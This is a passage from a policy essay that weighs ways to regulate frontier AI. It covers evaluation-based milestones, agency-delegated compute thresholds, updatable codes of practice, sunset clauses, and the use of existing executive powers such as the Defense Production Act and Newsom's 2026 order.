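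This design is also limited by its reliance on evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues point out can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A milestone therefore needs a wide safety margin, which brings back some of the disadvantages of acting early.

Delegating a threshold to an agency lets the agency change it without a new statute. SB 1047 would have given this power to a state agency and its Board of Frontier Models, which *Historical Lessons for AI Regulation* (2026) describes as able to define the covered models within the limits of the bill's text. The European Commission can already amend its threshold and add individual models below it, but the general threshold is still 10^25. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation,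 also favors a flexible scope, partly to keep the states' definitions aligned. Nobody has yet had to rely on a delegated threshold in an emergency, so there is little evidence for this approach.

Codes that officials can update have a better record. The EU's experts wrote the Code of Practice in under ten months, while the standards bodies missed their deadline for high-risk systems. The Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches also fits the Hugging Face attack, which happened a year after the Code was finished. But companies can refuse to sign the Code. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that premature rules could "risk ossification", so they recommended regular technical updates. They also proposed starting with standards and reporting, and reserving licensing for models with clear evidence of large-scale danger.

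An expiry date makes an early law easier to accept, because lawmakers must renew it or let it lapse. This has rarely been tried in frontier AI law. The closest proposal is a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which would require public safety frameworks nationwide and block state laws on AI development for three years. The time limit applies to the ban on state laws, so states would not permanently lose the power to pass them. But three years is a long time in frontier AI, since only 890 days passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and Hugging Face's notice.

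Existing powers are the fastest option. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and the record partly supports him. The Defense Production Act produced a mandatory survey in 88 days, and the export-control letter took effect on delivery. California's Attorney General could investigate OpenAI immediately under a 2025 agreement. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom used his authority over state agencies in September 2026 to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed.

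Governments can use these powers quickly because a legislature granted them years earlier for some other purpose, which is also why they are poorly suited to AI. The survey could gather information but not require a safeguard. The letter could restrict foreign users but, on paper, left Americans free to use the same model. Newsom's order produced recommendations that need a new statute before they bind any developer.
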